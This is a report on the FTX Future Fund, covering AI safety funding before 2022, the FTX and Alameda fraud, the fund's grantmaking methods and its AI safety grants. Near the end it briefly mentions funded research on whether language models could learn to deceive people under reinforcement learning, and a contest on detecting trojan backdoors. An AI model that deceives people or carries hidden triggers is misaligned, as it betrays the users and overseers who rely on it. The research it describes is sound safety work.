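# The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and its consequences for AI safety

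## Who funded AI safety before 2022, and what FTX was

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety research. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for it. The fund opened in February 2022. In November its team resigned over possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

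The fund became one of the largest sources of money for AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that it gave the field about $32 million between February and August 2022. The larger loss was the future funding that people had expected before the collapse. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts this loss at several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes the fund's donors supported. Organisations had hired and planned on that expectation. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

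### A small field with few donors

In this report, AI safety means work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. It consists of technical research, such as how to make a system reliably do what its users intend, and work on strategy and policy. In 2022 the field was still tiny. Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that around 300 people in the world worked on it directly, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,500. About two thirds of them did technical research. Hilton estimated that spending on reducing the worst risks from AI was around $50 million in 2020, while companies and governments spent billions that year on making AI more capable.

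80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that donors connected with the effective altruism movement gave about $416 million to all causes in 2019, including $185 million to global health and $40 million to AI risk. It averaged three years of grants from Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder, and added guesses for everyone else. The averaging was necessary because Open Philanthropy often recorded a grant of three or more years entirely in its first year, so a couple of large grants could distort a single year's total. 80,000 Hours warned readers to treat all the figures as extremely rough, but the AI risk figure is close enough to Hilton's for the following year to show that funding was in the tens of millions of dollars.

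The movement's leading members wanted AI to get a larger share of its resources. At a 2020 meeting, staff of its main organisations said that AI should get 28% of the movement's combined money and labour, while 80,000 Hours estimated that it was getting 13%. The meeting leaned towards people who already worked on long-term risks, so they weren't a neutral sample, but they would soon be advising a new donor.

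Most of the existing money came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy chose where their money went. Its median AI safety grant over the years was about $257,000 and its average $1.67 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, and a gap that wide means that a few very large grants made up much of the total. (Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists its giving for 2025 at $400 million, ten times what the whole field received in 2019.)

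The second large donor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. He gave mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which computes an allocation from evaluators' and donors' estimates of how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant. He had pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That came to $14.4 million for 2021, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports grants of $22 million. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* attributes most of that year's rise in his giving to the price of ether. Cryptocurrency was therefore already paying for a good part of AI safety before FTX gave the field any money, and a donor with a crypto fortune would not have looked strange to people in the field.

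Individuals and very small projects applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant was about $25,000. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and hoped to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, according to its *May 2021* report (2021). Some of its own money came from the big donors. *July 2021*, the fund's next report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, recorded $675,000 from Tallinn in a period when the fund paid out $982,469. A researcher turned down by one of the three funders could apply to the others, but much of the money came from the same two fortunes.

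Meanwhile, the number of organisations was growing. Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research all started or began growing quickly in 2021. Anthropic, as a company, could raise money from investors, but the non-profits needed grants.

### Effective altruism and the donor it produced

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its introduction, *What are the best ways to help others?*, lists global poverty, animal suffering and catastrophic risks from AI among the problems its members work on. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that the movement had only about 7,400 active members.

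Many of them get from that general aim to AI safety through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that people who will live later count for as much as people alive now, and that there could be trillions upon trillions of them if humanity survives. Even a small improvement in the odds of a long and good future would then affect far more lives than almost anything one can do for the present. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) identifies the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, as longtermism's best-known advocate.

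Extinction is the most obvious way to lose such a future, and AI could cause it. Hilton guessed that there was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years, though he acknowledged that some experts said 0.5% and others more than 50%. Anyone who accepts the argument and any number in that range will think $50 million a year is far too little. People can reach a similar view without longtermism, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is bad enough for those already alive, but Bankman-Fried's philanthropy adopted the longtermist argument.

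Earning to give means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the pay, instead of working for a charity. The reasoning is that a banker's donations can employ several charity workers, while the banker would have been only one. MacAskill suggested this to Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Fortune (2022) reports that he did so over lunch. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, remembered meeting Bankman-Fried when MacAskill spoke to a student group at MIT, which is broadly consistent with Fortune's account. Bankman-Fried had shared his parents' utilitarian view that one should do whatever relieves the most suffering since childhood, and he "bought in instantly", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism*.

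He then did more or less what MacAskill had suggested. On graduating in 2014 he joined the trading firm Jane Street, and by his own account gave about half his salary to animal-welfare groups and to organisations that recruit for effective altruism. After that came a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, as Georgetown University's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* recounts, and then his own companies: first Alameda Research, a trading firm, and in 2019 FTX. (A dispute split Alameda's staff in 2018; it belongs with the later question of what the movement's leaders knew.)

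By July 2021, Bankman-Fried had changed the movement's finances, at least on paper. That month, 80,000 Hours estimated that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruist causes. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion. The founders of FTX, a company then two years old, accounted for $16.5 billion, more than a third of the total. The movement was giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the committed wealth.

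The same article warned that these figures were fragile, because FTX could lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor, and its share price would probably collapse if the founders tried to sell a large part of their shares. These were sensible risks to list for anyone with most of their wealth in a young crypto company, but the article did not mention the possibility that FTX was spending its customers' money, which is what happened.

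Bankman-Fried was publicly admired before FTX collapsed. In October 2021 Todd told a conference in London, in the talk published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, that perhaps 1,000 people had been seriously steering their careers by effective altruism in 2015, and that one of them, Bankman-Fried, was now the richest person in the world under 30. Todd called this a pretty good base rate, but it was a weak one because it rested on a single case chosen for its success. He concluded that the movement should aim higher, with projects able to spend $100 million a year. On its podcast, 80,000 Hours introduced Bankman-Fried as a long-time vegan who slept on a beanbag at the office and still lived with roommates. In January 2022, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen called him perhaps the world's leading practitioner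 of earning money to give it away.

### What FTX and Alameda did

An exchange is a marketplace run by a company. Customers send in dollars or coins, which the company credits to their accounts. The exchange's software matches buyers with sellers, and the company takes a small fee on each trade. FTX customers could also bet with borrowed money. To keep a customer's balance from falling below zero, the software automatically closes the bets when losses have nearly used up the account. The company is supposed to have customers' deposits available when they ask for them back.

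Alameda was a trading firm that bought and sold cryptocurrencies for its own profit. It also supplied liquidity on FTX, meaning it stood ready to buy or sell so that other customers could always find someone to trade with. Most exchanges want firms like this, but Alameda was unusual because Bankman-Fried controlled both it and the exchange. He told investors that Alameda was just another customer with no special privileges. In December 2022, the US securities regulator, the SEC, alleged that this was false.

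Customers' money reached Alameda in two ways. The first was through bank accounts. Customers who wanted to deposit dollars wired them to accounts that Alameda controlled because, Bankman-Fried claimed, FTX could not at first get accounts of its own. Some of these accounts belonged to North Dimension, an Alameda company whose website presented it as an online electronics shop. The site contained misspelled words and did not mention FTX, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). FTX credited the customers as if it had received the dollars, although Alameda had them.

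The other way was in FTX's software. In August 2019, about four months after the exchange opened, Bankman-Fried had the code written so that Alameda's account could go below zero, as del Valle reported in *How SBF allegedly used his hedge fund as his "personal piggy bank"* (2022), summarising the SEC's complaint. FTX also exempted Alameda from the risk controls that applied to other customers. Because its account could go negative without limit and the software would never close it, Alameda in effect had an unlimited loan from the other customers, who did not know they were lending.

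For example, a customer wires $1,000 to FTX, sees a balance of $1,000 on the screen, and has no reason to doubt it. Alameda takes the money and buys a stake in a start-up. FTX still owes the customer $1,000, but the debt is now backed by Alameda's ability to pay. As long as only a few customers withdraw at a time, FTX can pay them out of other people's deposits and nobody notices. If a large share of customers withdraw at once, FTX doesn't have enough money to pay them.

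Alameda had assets to set against what it had taken, but a good part of them were tokens connected with FTX, which the SEC described as overvalued and hard to sell. Their price depended on confidence in FTX, so they would lose their value just when Alameda needed to sell them. The rest of the money had gone to private investments, luxury condominiums and political campaigns, according to Fox Business' *SEC charges Bankman-Fried for alleged 'massive, years-long fraud'*.

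Only a small circle of insiders knew, according to the derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2022), which named three of them: Bankman-Fried; Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda; and Gary Wang, the co-founder who had helped write the code. All of this was still secret in early 2022, when a charity looking at FTX from outside would have seen a profitable exchange with famous investors and the quarterback Tom Brady in its advertisements.

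### The FTX Foundation

FTX's charitable arm grew in stages, and its start date is unclear. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the FTX Foundation began in February 2021. Yet 80,000 Hours wrote in July of that year that the founders had not created a foundation. The early version was probably little more than a company giving scheme. FTX and its customers gave more than $24 million in total through user fees, donations and a matching programme, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022).

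The foundation then started a climate programme in July 2021 and, in late October, a fellowship to bring effective altruists to the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. In February 2022, according to the EA Forum's *FTX Foundation*, it added a programme for global poverty and animal welfare and another for the long-term future, called the Future Fund. Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor, and the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps up to $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. The upper figure was more than twice what the entire effective altruism movement had been giving away each year.

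Bankman-Fried hired Nick Beckstead, who had made grants in the same area at Open Philanthropy, to run the foundation. This mattered a lot to people in AI safety because they already knew him as a grantmaker. MacAskill was also involved. Some of the people at the top of the foundation also ran the companies that funded it. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Ellison, Wang and FTX's engineering director, Nishad Singh, among the foundation's leadership and staff, alongside Beckstead and Bankman-Fried. Such overlap is common in company foundations.

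Much of the money in this field passes through another organization before it reaches the people who do the work. A new research group often has no charitable status, and getting it takes time and lawyers. So the group finds a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant on its behalf, holds the money and takes legal responsibility for how the group spends it. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as the receiving charity for the $1,417,000 that Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2021.

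The Centre, in turn, was legally part of a pair of charities, one British and one American, that took the name Effective Ventures and also housed 80,000 Hours. The arrangement saved small projects a lot of paperwork. It also put many projects inside the same legal entities, so a claim against one project's grant would be a claim against the charity that held the money for the others.

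## How the Future Fund chose its grants, February to October 2022

The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 with a team of four: Beckstead (chief executive), MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined them by the end of June. The fund aimed to grant at least $100 million that year, or at least $20 million for each of the five team members.

*Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) listed AI, biological catastrophes, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself among the fund's areas of interest. Nobody on the team ran any one area, because the team wanted to see what came in before specialising. The fund would support companies as well as charities, and it set no limit on how much an applicant could ask for. It was most interested in "massively scalable" projects,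 which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively, potentially more than the whole field of AI safety spent in 2020.

MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, gave the arithmetic behind this. He put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and assumed that the movement's wealth would earn about 5% a year after inflation, or roughly $2 billion. If the Future Fund gave away $300 million in 2022, that would still be $1.2 billion less than one year's return on Bankman-Fried and Wang's wealth. He therefore valued projects that could use a lot of money, even if each dollar did somewhat less good. MacAskill acknowledged that FTX might crash, but he expected the total to grow. But most of this wealth was a stake in FTX, so a 5% return on it was not cash that anyone could grant.

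The team planned to spend the year running "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give money at scale. It started with an open call for applications and with regranting, in which people outside the staff recommend grants from a budget. It planned to offer prizes and recruit founders later. Open Philanthropy already funded much of the same work, and one forum member asked what a second large funder would add. Beckstead replied that the two funders had very similar worldviews, and that the new methods might lead to projects that would not otherwise exist.

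The fund also ran a smaller test, offering prizes for project ideas, and received close to 1,000 in about a week. In *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022), Beckstead wrote that none was exceptional enough to earn more than the standard $5,000, and that the team already knew most of the ideas it liked.

### The open call

Applicants had three weeks, until 21 March, to fill in an online form. One question was how much money the project could use each year at its largest scale. New organisations also sent a one-minute video. The fund aimed to decide most cases within 14 days.

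More than 1,700 applications arrived. Two people reviewed each one, and the first gave it a score out of ten. For most of the applications that eventually won money, the team also consulted two or more experts in the subject. It funded 69, about 4%, for a total of $27 million. (The same June report also gives the total as $26 million.)

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that first reviewers gave 20% of applications a score of 6 or higher, and that the fund paid for only 18% of those. On 1,700 applications, that is about 340 high scorers and about 61 grants, so nearly all of the 69 winners came from the top fifth. The team could reject most of the lower-scoring applications quickly because they had little to do with its aims, and it spent much of its time arguing over borderline cases.

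About 12% of applications took longer than the promised two weeks, some much longer. By 10 May, about 99% of applicants had a decision.

University administrators had trouble finding out who would be paying them. Staff at the University of California's Santa Cruz and Irvine campuses asked for proof of the foundation's legal existence or charitable status, and in June Irvine still could not confirm that the foundation was tax-exempt. Beckstead told another applicant that the money might come from a non-profit called FTX Foundation Inc., from a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants), or, if it was an investment, from some other entity. The choice depended on the circumstances of each grant.

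### Regranting

The team designed the regranting programme in early January and tested it with about 20 people from late February. In early April it expanded to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly near the lower end. More than 50 others became "grant recommenders", who had a fast-track form but no budget. The fund partly randomised who took part and in which role, to compare the two versions and to limit resentment among people it left out. It set aside over $100 million for the trial, which was to run until the end of September.

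A regrantor found a person or project, dealt with the recipient and sent the fund a recommendation. The staff presumed they would approve it, checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and typically answered within 72 hours. The fund then paid the recipient of any approved grant. At the launch, the Future Fund told regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that other effective altruist funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

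The team's favourite example was Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, thought it promising and offered to fund full-time work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, which let Leach accept before a law firm's offer expired. An ordinary funder would probably have been too slow, and might never have come across the paper.

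The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later put its own money into projects they had started, and active regrantors could also get larger budgets. Paying by volume gives people a reason to hand out more money. The quality element counteracted this, but it partly measured whether the fund's staff liked a project rather than whether the project worked. Manifund, which later copied the regranting model, didn't pay its regrantors at first because one of its founders suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives.

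By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth $31 million. More than half of the regrantors had made none, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) put regrantors' commitments at over $50 million by 1 September, about half of what the fund had set aside. (ChainCatcher added this to $160 million committed by the staff, but the larger number may already include the smaller. Manifund's figure of about $100 million regranted in six months looks like the budget and not the spending.)

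### Staff-led grants and the June totals

The team also made 25 grants and investments of its own choosing, worth $73 million in total. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for regranting, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a $10 million investment in a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Beckstead had made grants this way at Open Philanthropy, and the team did not consider the method a test of anything new.

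The table shows where the money had gone by June. The averages are worked out from the totals, and some columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Average | $500,000 or more | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $390,000 | 14, worth $15M | 15, worth $5M |
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 11, worth $23M | 60, worth $11M |
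| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 16, worth $71M | 1, worth $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | $504,000 | 41, worth $109M | 76, worth $20M |

The fund existed to test new ways of giving, but it gave out 55% of its money in the old way, through experienced staff backing projects they knew about. The 41 largest grants made up $109 million of the $132 million, or 83%, while the 119 grants under $50,000 totaled only $2 million. Even among regrantors, 11 large grants made up about three quarters of the money.

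AI received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, many of them small grants to students and people changing careers. So someone in AI safety who got FTX money in the first half of 2022 most likely got it on a single regrantor's recommendation.

### What the team thought had worked

Beckstead and colleagues judged that the open call had gone "somewhat worse than expected". It took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent. They had wanted technology founders from outside effective altruism to propose new projects, but few did. Most of the good applications came from people already working in these areas or already in the movement. Some applicants responded to the request for massively scalable projects by asking for tens or even hundreds of millions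 of dollars at once, when the team wanted projects that started small and could grow later. The team still considered the return on time and money reasonable.

A commenter, Locke_USA, objected to the conclusion about outside founders. Locke_USA argued that someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement would struggle to hear about the call, think of a project and write it up within three weeks, so the result was weak evidence about whether such people existed. Another commenter, Minh Nguyen, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and had links to effective altruism, but did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The objection seems right to me, because the test could show that a short call fails to reach outsiders, but not that every open call would.

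The team was most excited about regranting. Most regrants went to people or projects that the staff would not otherwise have known about, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The team also estimated that about 80% of the money had gone to grants it would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor, and offered this as a sign that little had been wasted. The estimate also suggests that regrantors mostly shared the staff's taste, so they introduced the fund to new people more than to new views.

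The team made all of these judgements itself, within four months of the launch. It wrote that it was too early to tell whether the new projects were any good.

### The argument over fast money

By spring, many people in effective altruism were uneasy about the new money. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, a forum member who had lived on about $12,000 a year after university wrote that it felt surreal to be able to apply for a salary five times as large.

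Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, developed the unease into two arguments, that the spending looked bad and that it could distort people's judgement. A movement that had told people a few thousand dollars could save a life was now paying for students' flights, retreats and restaurant dinners, and both outsiders and committed members found this wasteful and self-serving. A student who starts a longtermist group can also get pay, travel and free meals, and so has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met organisers who weren't convinced by the philosophy but took part for the money. If money distorts everyone else's judgement, the movement has to rely on the judgement of the few people who hand it out. Rosenfeld still thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile.

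Some of the replies defended spending on principle. One commenter, evhub, had been put off in earlier years by the movement's reluctance to spend, reasoning that people who truly believed in their cause would pay for whatever advanced it. Benjamin Todd argued that frugality had been useful mainly as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, and that the movement now needed other signals. MacAskill accepted much of the criticism but thought the danger of doing too little was just as real and easier to overlook. He also presented regranting as a partial remedy, since someone with an unorthodox idea could now approach many funders with different views. Regranting did spread judgement among more people, but every regrantor's budget still came from the same fund.

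Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, answered people who thought the fund approved grants with hardly any checks. A staff member or regrantor first recommended the grant. Another person screened it for warning signs and raised any legal, publicity or community risks with colleagues. Technical experts reviewed it when needed. A second staff member then had to endorse it, and someone else gave final approval. Checks on regrants focused on avoiding harm. The small team could do this because it relied on over a dozen outside advisers, including staff at Open Philanthropy.

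This was more vetting than the critics had assumed, but Beckstead told one commenter that the team estimated costs and benefits mainly when it disagreed about a large grant or a whole area, which covered a minority of decisions. Otherwise it looked at whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete the plans were and how fast the budget could sensibly grow. MacAskill cited the open call's rejection rate of over 95% as evidence of a high bar. Another commenter, Linch, replied that such rates depend heavily on who applies, and that Walmart in Washington had reportedly rejected 97.4% of its applicants in 2014.

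Beckstead also wrote that the fund had done little community-building, and only very recently. Seven weeks later, the June update listed effective altruism as the fund's largest category, at $34 million. The fund may have committed some of that money after his post, and not all of it paid for the retreats and dinners that people were complaining about, but the criticism applied to the fund more than his reply suggested.

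Rejected applicants complained most about not being told why. One commenter, Tee, warned that an established organisation could be destabilised if its supporters asked why the largest new funder had rejected it and its leaders couldn't answer. Beckstead and Bankman-Fried replied that a small team could not write useful comments on so many applications. Ferenc Huszár found this hard to reconcile with the fund's confidence that it could judge them all in two weeks. Robert Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, thought that writing feedback would take time away from assessing grants, and Beckstead feared angry applicants and lawsuits. Others suggested a quicker compromise in which reviewers would tick boxes and applicants would receive the matching paragraphs. John Maxwell had seen this work at the recruitment company TripleByte, where the fear of lawsuits had proved exaggerated. Beckstead said he would reconsider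 before the next open call, but the fund never held another.

Another complaint, that the fund did not publish its list of regrantors, became more serious when the open call ended. When a commenter asked for the list in July, several people defended the secrecy. Jeff Kaufman expected that applicants would swamp anyone on a public list. Ryan Carey thought that people would game the system by looking for the one regrantor willing to fund a harmful project. Gavin, another commenter, added that a known regrantor could never be sure why anyone was being friendly. But Gavin also saw the risk of nepotism, and pointed out that the open call had given people without connections another way in. After it closed, they had to hope that a regrantor would find them. Screening for conflicts of interest could catch a grant to a regrantor's partner or employer, but it could not help good researchers whom no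 regrantor had met.

Outsiders also had trouble judging the results. In May Peter Wildeford noted that it was hard to criticise the fund's grants when many were not public. Bankman-Fried agreed, though he was puzzled that people were upset about grants they couldn't name. The fund put lists of its public grants online by the end of June. Wildeford also asked whether putting "FTX" in the fund's name had been a mistake, since a scandal at the company could then damage effective altruism. Nobody from the fund answered, and in September his question ranked only eighth among the 16 main comments on the post.

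### The evaluations that never appeared

In its June update, the team promised to systematically review the regranting process and the quality of the grants when the trial ended, and then decide whether to continue. It also said it was working on a standard method for estimating how much good each grant or investment did for its cost. The team resigned in November without publishing the review or the method. An October review could not have settled much anyway, since most of the projects were only a few months old.

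The fund had known that people wanted this kind of checking. In the comments on *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, the entry that at one point had the most votes proposed reviewing past grants, including those made by regrantors, to see which had held up over time. It was also the oldest entry, so it had had longer to collect votes. The fund gave it an honourable mention and $1,000.

Parker Whitfill explained in a comment on the June update how the fund could measure its effect. If it used scores to decide marginal cases, it could compare projects just above the cut-off with projects just below. These would have been about equally promising at the start, so any later difference would mostly reflect the money. The fund could also use the partial randomisation of regrantors to learn what kind of person makes better grants. Both methods required someone to look up the rejected applicants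 as well as the successful ones a few years later, but the fund no longer existed by then.

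## What FTX money paid for in AI safety

The Future Fund approved about $32 million of AI safety grants between February and August 2022. Other published totals range from $20 million to more than $530 million. They cover different dates, and the largest includes an investment in an AI company.

### How much went to AI safety

In mid-June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 76 AI grants worth $20 million, out of $132 million for all causes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the same $20 million for February to June, and $32 million for February to the start of August. ChainCatcher's figure of $160 million for all causes is from 1 September. If these figures are all right, AI's share of new grant money rose from 15% before mid-June to more than 40% over the summer. A jump that large suggests that the overview counts as AI safety some grants that the fund had listed under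 other headings.

These are mostly totals of what the fund approved, and FTX may not have paid all of it. The overview says its figure is too high if many of the grants never arrived. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out everything after 1 August, and FTX was still sending money to AI safety groups in August, September and October. The overview excludes the later payments on the grounds that recipients had to return many of them.

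The fund's public lists of grants are too incomplete to show what it paid for in AI safety. In late July they had 112 entries worth about $91 million, but the fund had already made 262 grants and investments by mid-June. About 33 of the entries, worth roughly $13 million, describe work on AI safety or something close to it. Most of the missing grants were small. The fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000 by June, but the lists show only 14 of that size. Those 119 were worth only $2 million in total, so most of the missing money must have been in larger, unpublished grants.

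The fund's headings also affect which grants are counted as AI safety. By June its staff had made only one grant of their own under the AI heading, for $5 million. They had also given $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the main websites where AI safety researchers publish and argue, so that grant must have been under another heading, probably effective altruism. It should be included in an estimate of what FTX did for the AI safety field, but not in an estimate of what FTX spent on research.

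### The Anthropic shares

A few weeks after the bankruptcy, The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million on fighting the dangers of AI. Of this, *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* reports that $500 million went to Anthropic and that the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. About $6 million of that $30 million was for problems with large language models, such as their use to produce misinformation.

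The $500 million bought shares in Anthropic, and the Future Fund did not make the purchase. Unlike a charitable grant, which gives the donor no ownership, the investment bought a stake that could be sold, and the estate later sold it.

Even if one ignores the shares, not all of the $500 million should count as AI safety money, because Anthropic also builds the kind of AI system that its safety research is about, and building is expensive. The overview estimated that 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees worked on safety, at a cost of between $6.2 million and $32 million a year. The investment isn't comparable with a grant to a non-profit, though a supporter could argue for it on the grounds that safety research needs access to the most advanced models, so some of the building counts too.

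Four days after the bankruptcy filing, Kahn (2022) called Bankman-Fried a major donor to AI safety in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*. The grants alone made that description fair. The Future Fund's $132 million total also includes some investments it made itself, but they were far smaller than the Anthropic purchase.

### The largest recipients

| Recipient | Amount | Who chose it | What the money was for |
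|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ought | $5M | A regrantor | Elicit, a research assistant |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4M | Staff, for at least $2M | Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5M | Open call | Alignment theory |
| Manifold Markets | $1.5M | A regrantor, for $1M | Prediction markets |
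| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | Unclear | Alignment research, mostly not carried out with this money |

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, probably received the most. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports at least $6.5 million, citing a court motion by the bankrupt company. FTX sent the money between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). The company filed the motion because the Center had declined to account for the payments voluntarily. The Center was not on the fund's public lists in July. It may have received the staff's one $5 million AI grant, whose recipient the June update does not name, but that is a guess based on the size and the dates.

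Ought's $5 million was for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The link to safety is less obvious than for most of the other grants. People usually train an AI system by judging its results, but this stops working when the results are too hard to judge. Ought wanted systems that work through a problem in steps a person can follow and check, which it called process-based systems. Elicit was a way to develop the idea in a product that people used.

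A sceptic could object that Elicit was mainly a useful product and that the fund was paying to make language models more useful. The objection matters for the totals because the Elicit grant was a quarter of the AI money the fund had reported by June and nearly half of what regrantors had given to AI. The other 59 regrants averaged about $100,000.

Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote on the EA Forum that it had received about $4 million in grants. By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all of it on the programmes FTX wanted to support. Most of the work was on an office for people working on AI safety and related problems, the discussion site LessWrong, and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work. Lightcone had no charity of its own for this work, and the Center for Applied Rationality acted as its fiscal sponsor.

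News reports and the estate's complaint put Lightcone's total at $5 million. The extra $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up for a property purchase. A title company held it in escrow until the sale was complete, and Habryka said Lightcone never owned it. The sale went through on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The title company then tried to return the deposit to North Dimension, the Alameda company that had taken in FTX customers' dollars, so the money probably came from that company.

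The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on alignment, had spent little of its $1.25 million grant when FTX failed. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would set the money aside because it morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It returned the grant in 2024, minus expenses. ARC acknowledged that its decision was easier than most, because other supporters were happy to make up the difference. One of them was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $2.179 million in 2022, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. ARC appears in most lists of FTX's AI safety grants, but its grant paid for very little research.

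Manifold Markets is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the odds serve as forecasts. *April 2023*, a Long-Term Future Fund report (Bergal, 2023), lists $200,000 for Manifold's three founders in February 2022 for four months of work. A Future Fund regrantor then recommended a $1 million investment, and the Future Fund added a $500,000 grant for a market in which good forecasters could direct donations to charity. This $1.5 million is best left out of the AI total because Manifold was not an AI safety organisation, though better forecasts might help people prepare for advanced AI.

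### Universities, contests and individuals

About $4 million of the $13 million identifiable on the public lists went to university researchers. The largest of these grants, $1.5 million, went to Cornell for the mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. The FTX Future Fund singled out this grant as an AI project it might not have considered without its open call, and it had hoped for more such projects.

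Two grants went to the University of California, Berkeley. Anca Dragan's group was to receive $800,000 for algorithms that infer people's values from their behavior, so that an AI system can apply those values in new situations. Sergey Levine's group was to receive $600,000 to study whether language models could learn to deceive and persuade people when combined with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible.

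Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, had a $380,000 grant for an experiment on supervising language models. He planned to train versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this help made people without expertise better at judging those arguments. The experiment was another approach to the problem Ought was working on, how people can check answers they could not have produced themselves.

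The fund also paid for contests, which cost little and could attract researchers who had never worked on safety. One contest offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models are usually better at almost everything, so an exception may reveal a problem that will grow as companies build bigger ones. Another contest offered $50,000 for ways to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a neural network shows only under certain conditions. Testers would probably miss a trojan because they do not know the conditions.

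Regrantors put up to $490,000 into ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer programme in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students, or about $4,900 per place. They also offered up to $250,000 to AI Impacts, a small research group, to repeat its 2016 survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people. EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* puts the group's total funding from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, at a little over $180,000 by July 2022, so this one regrant could be worth more than years of that support.

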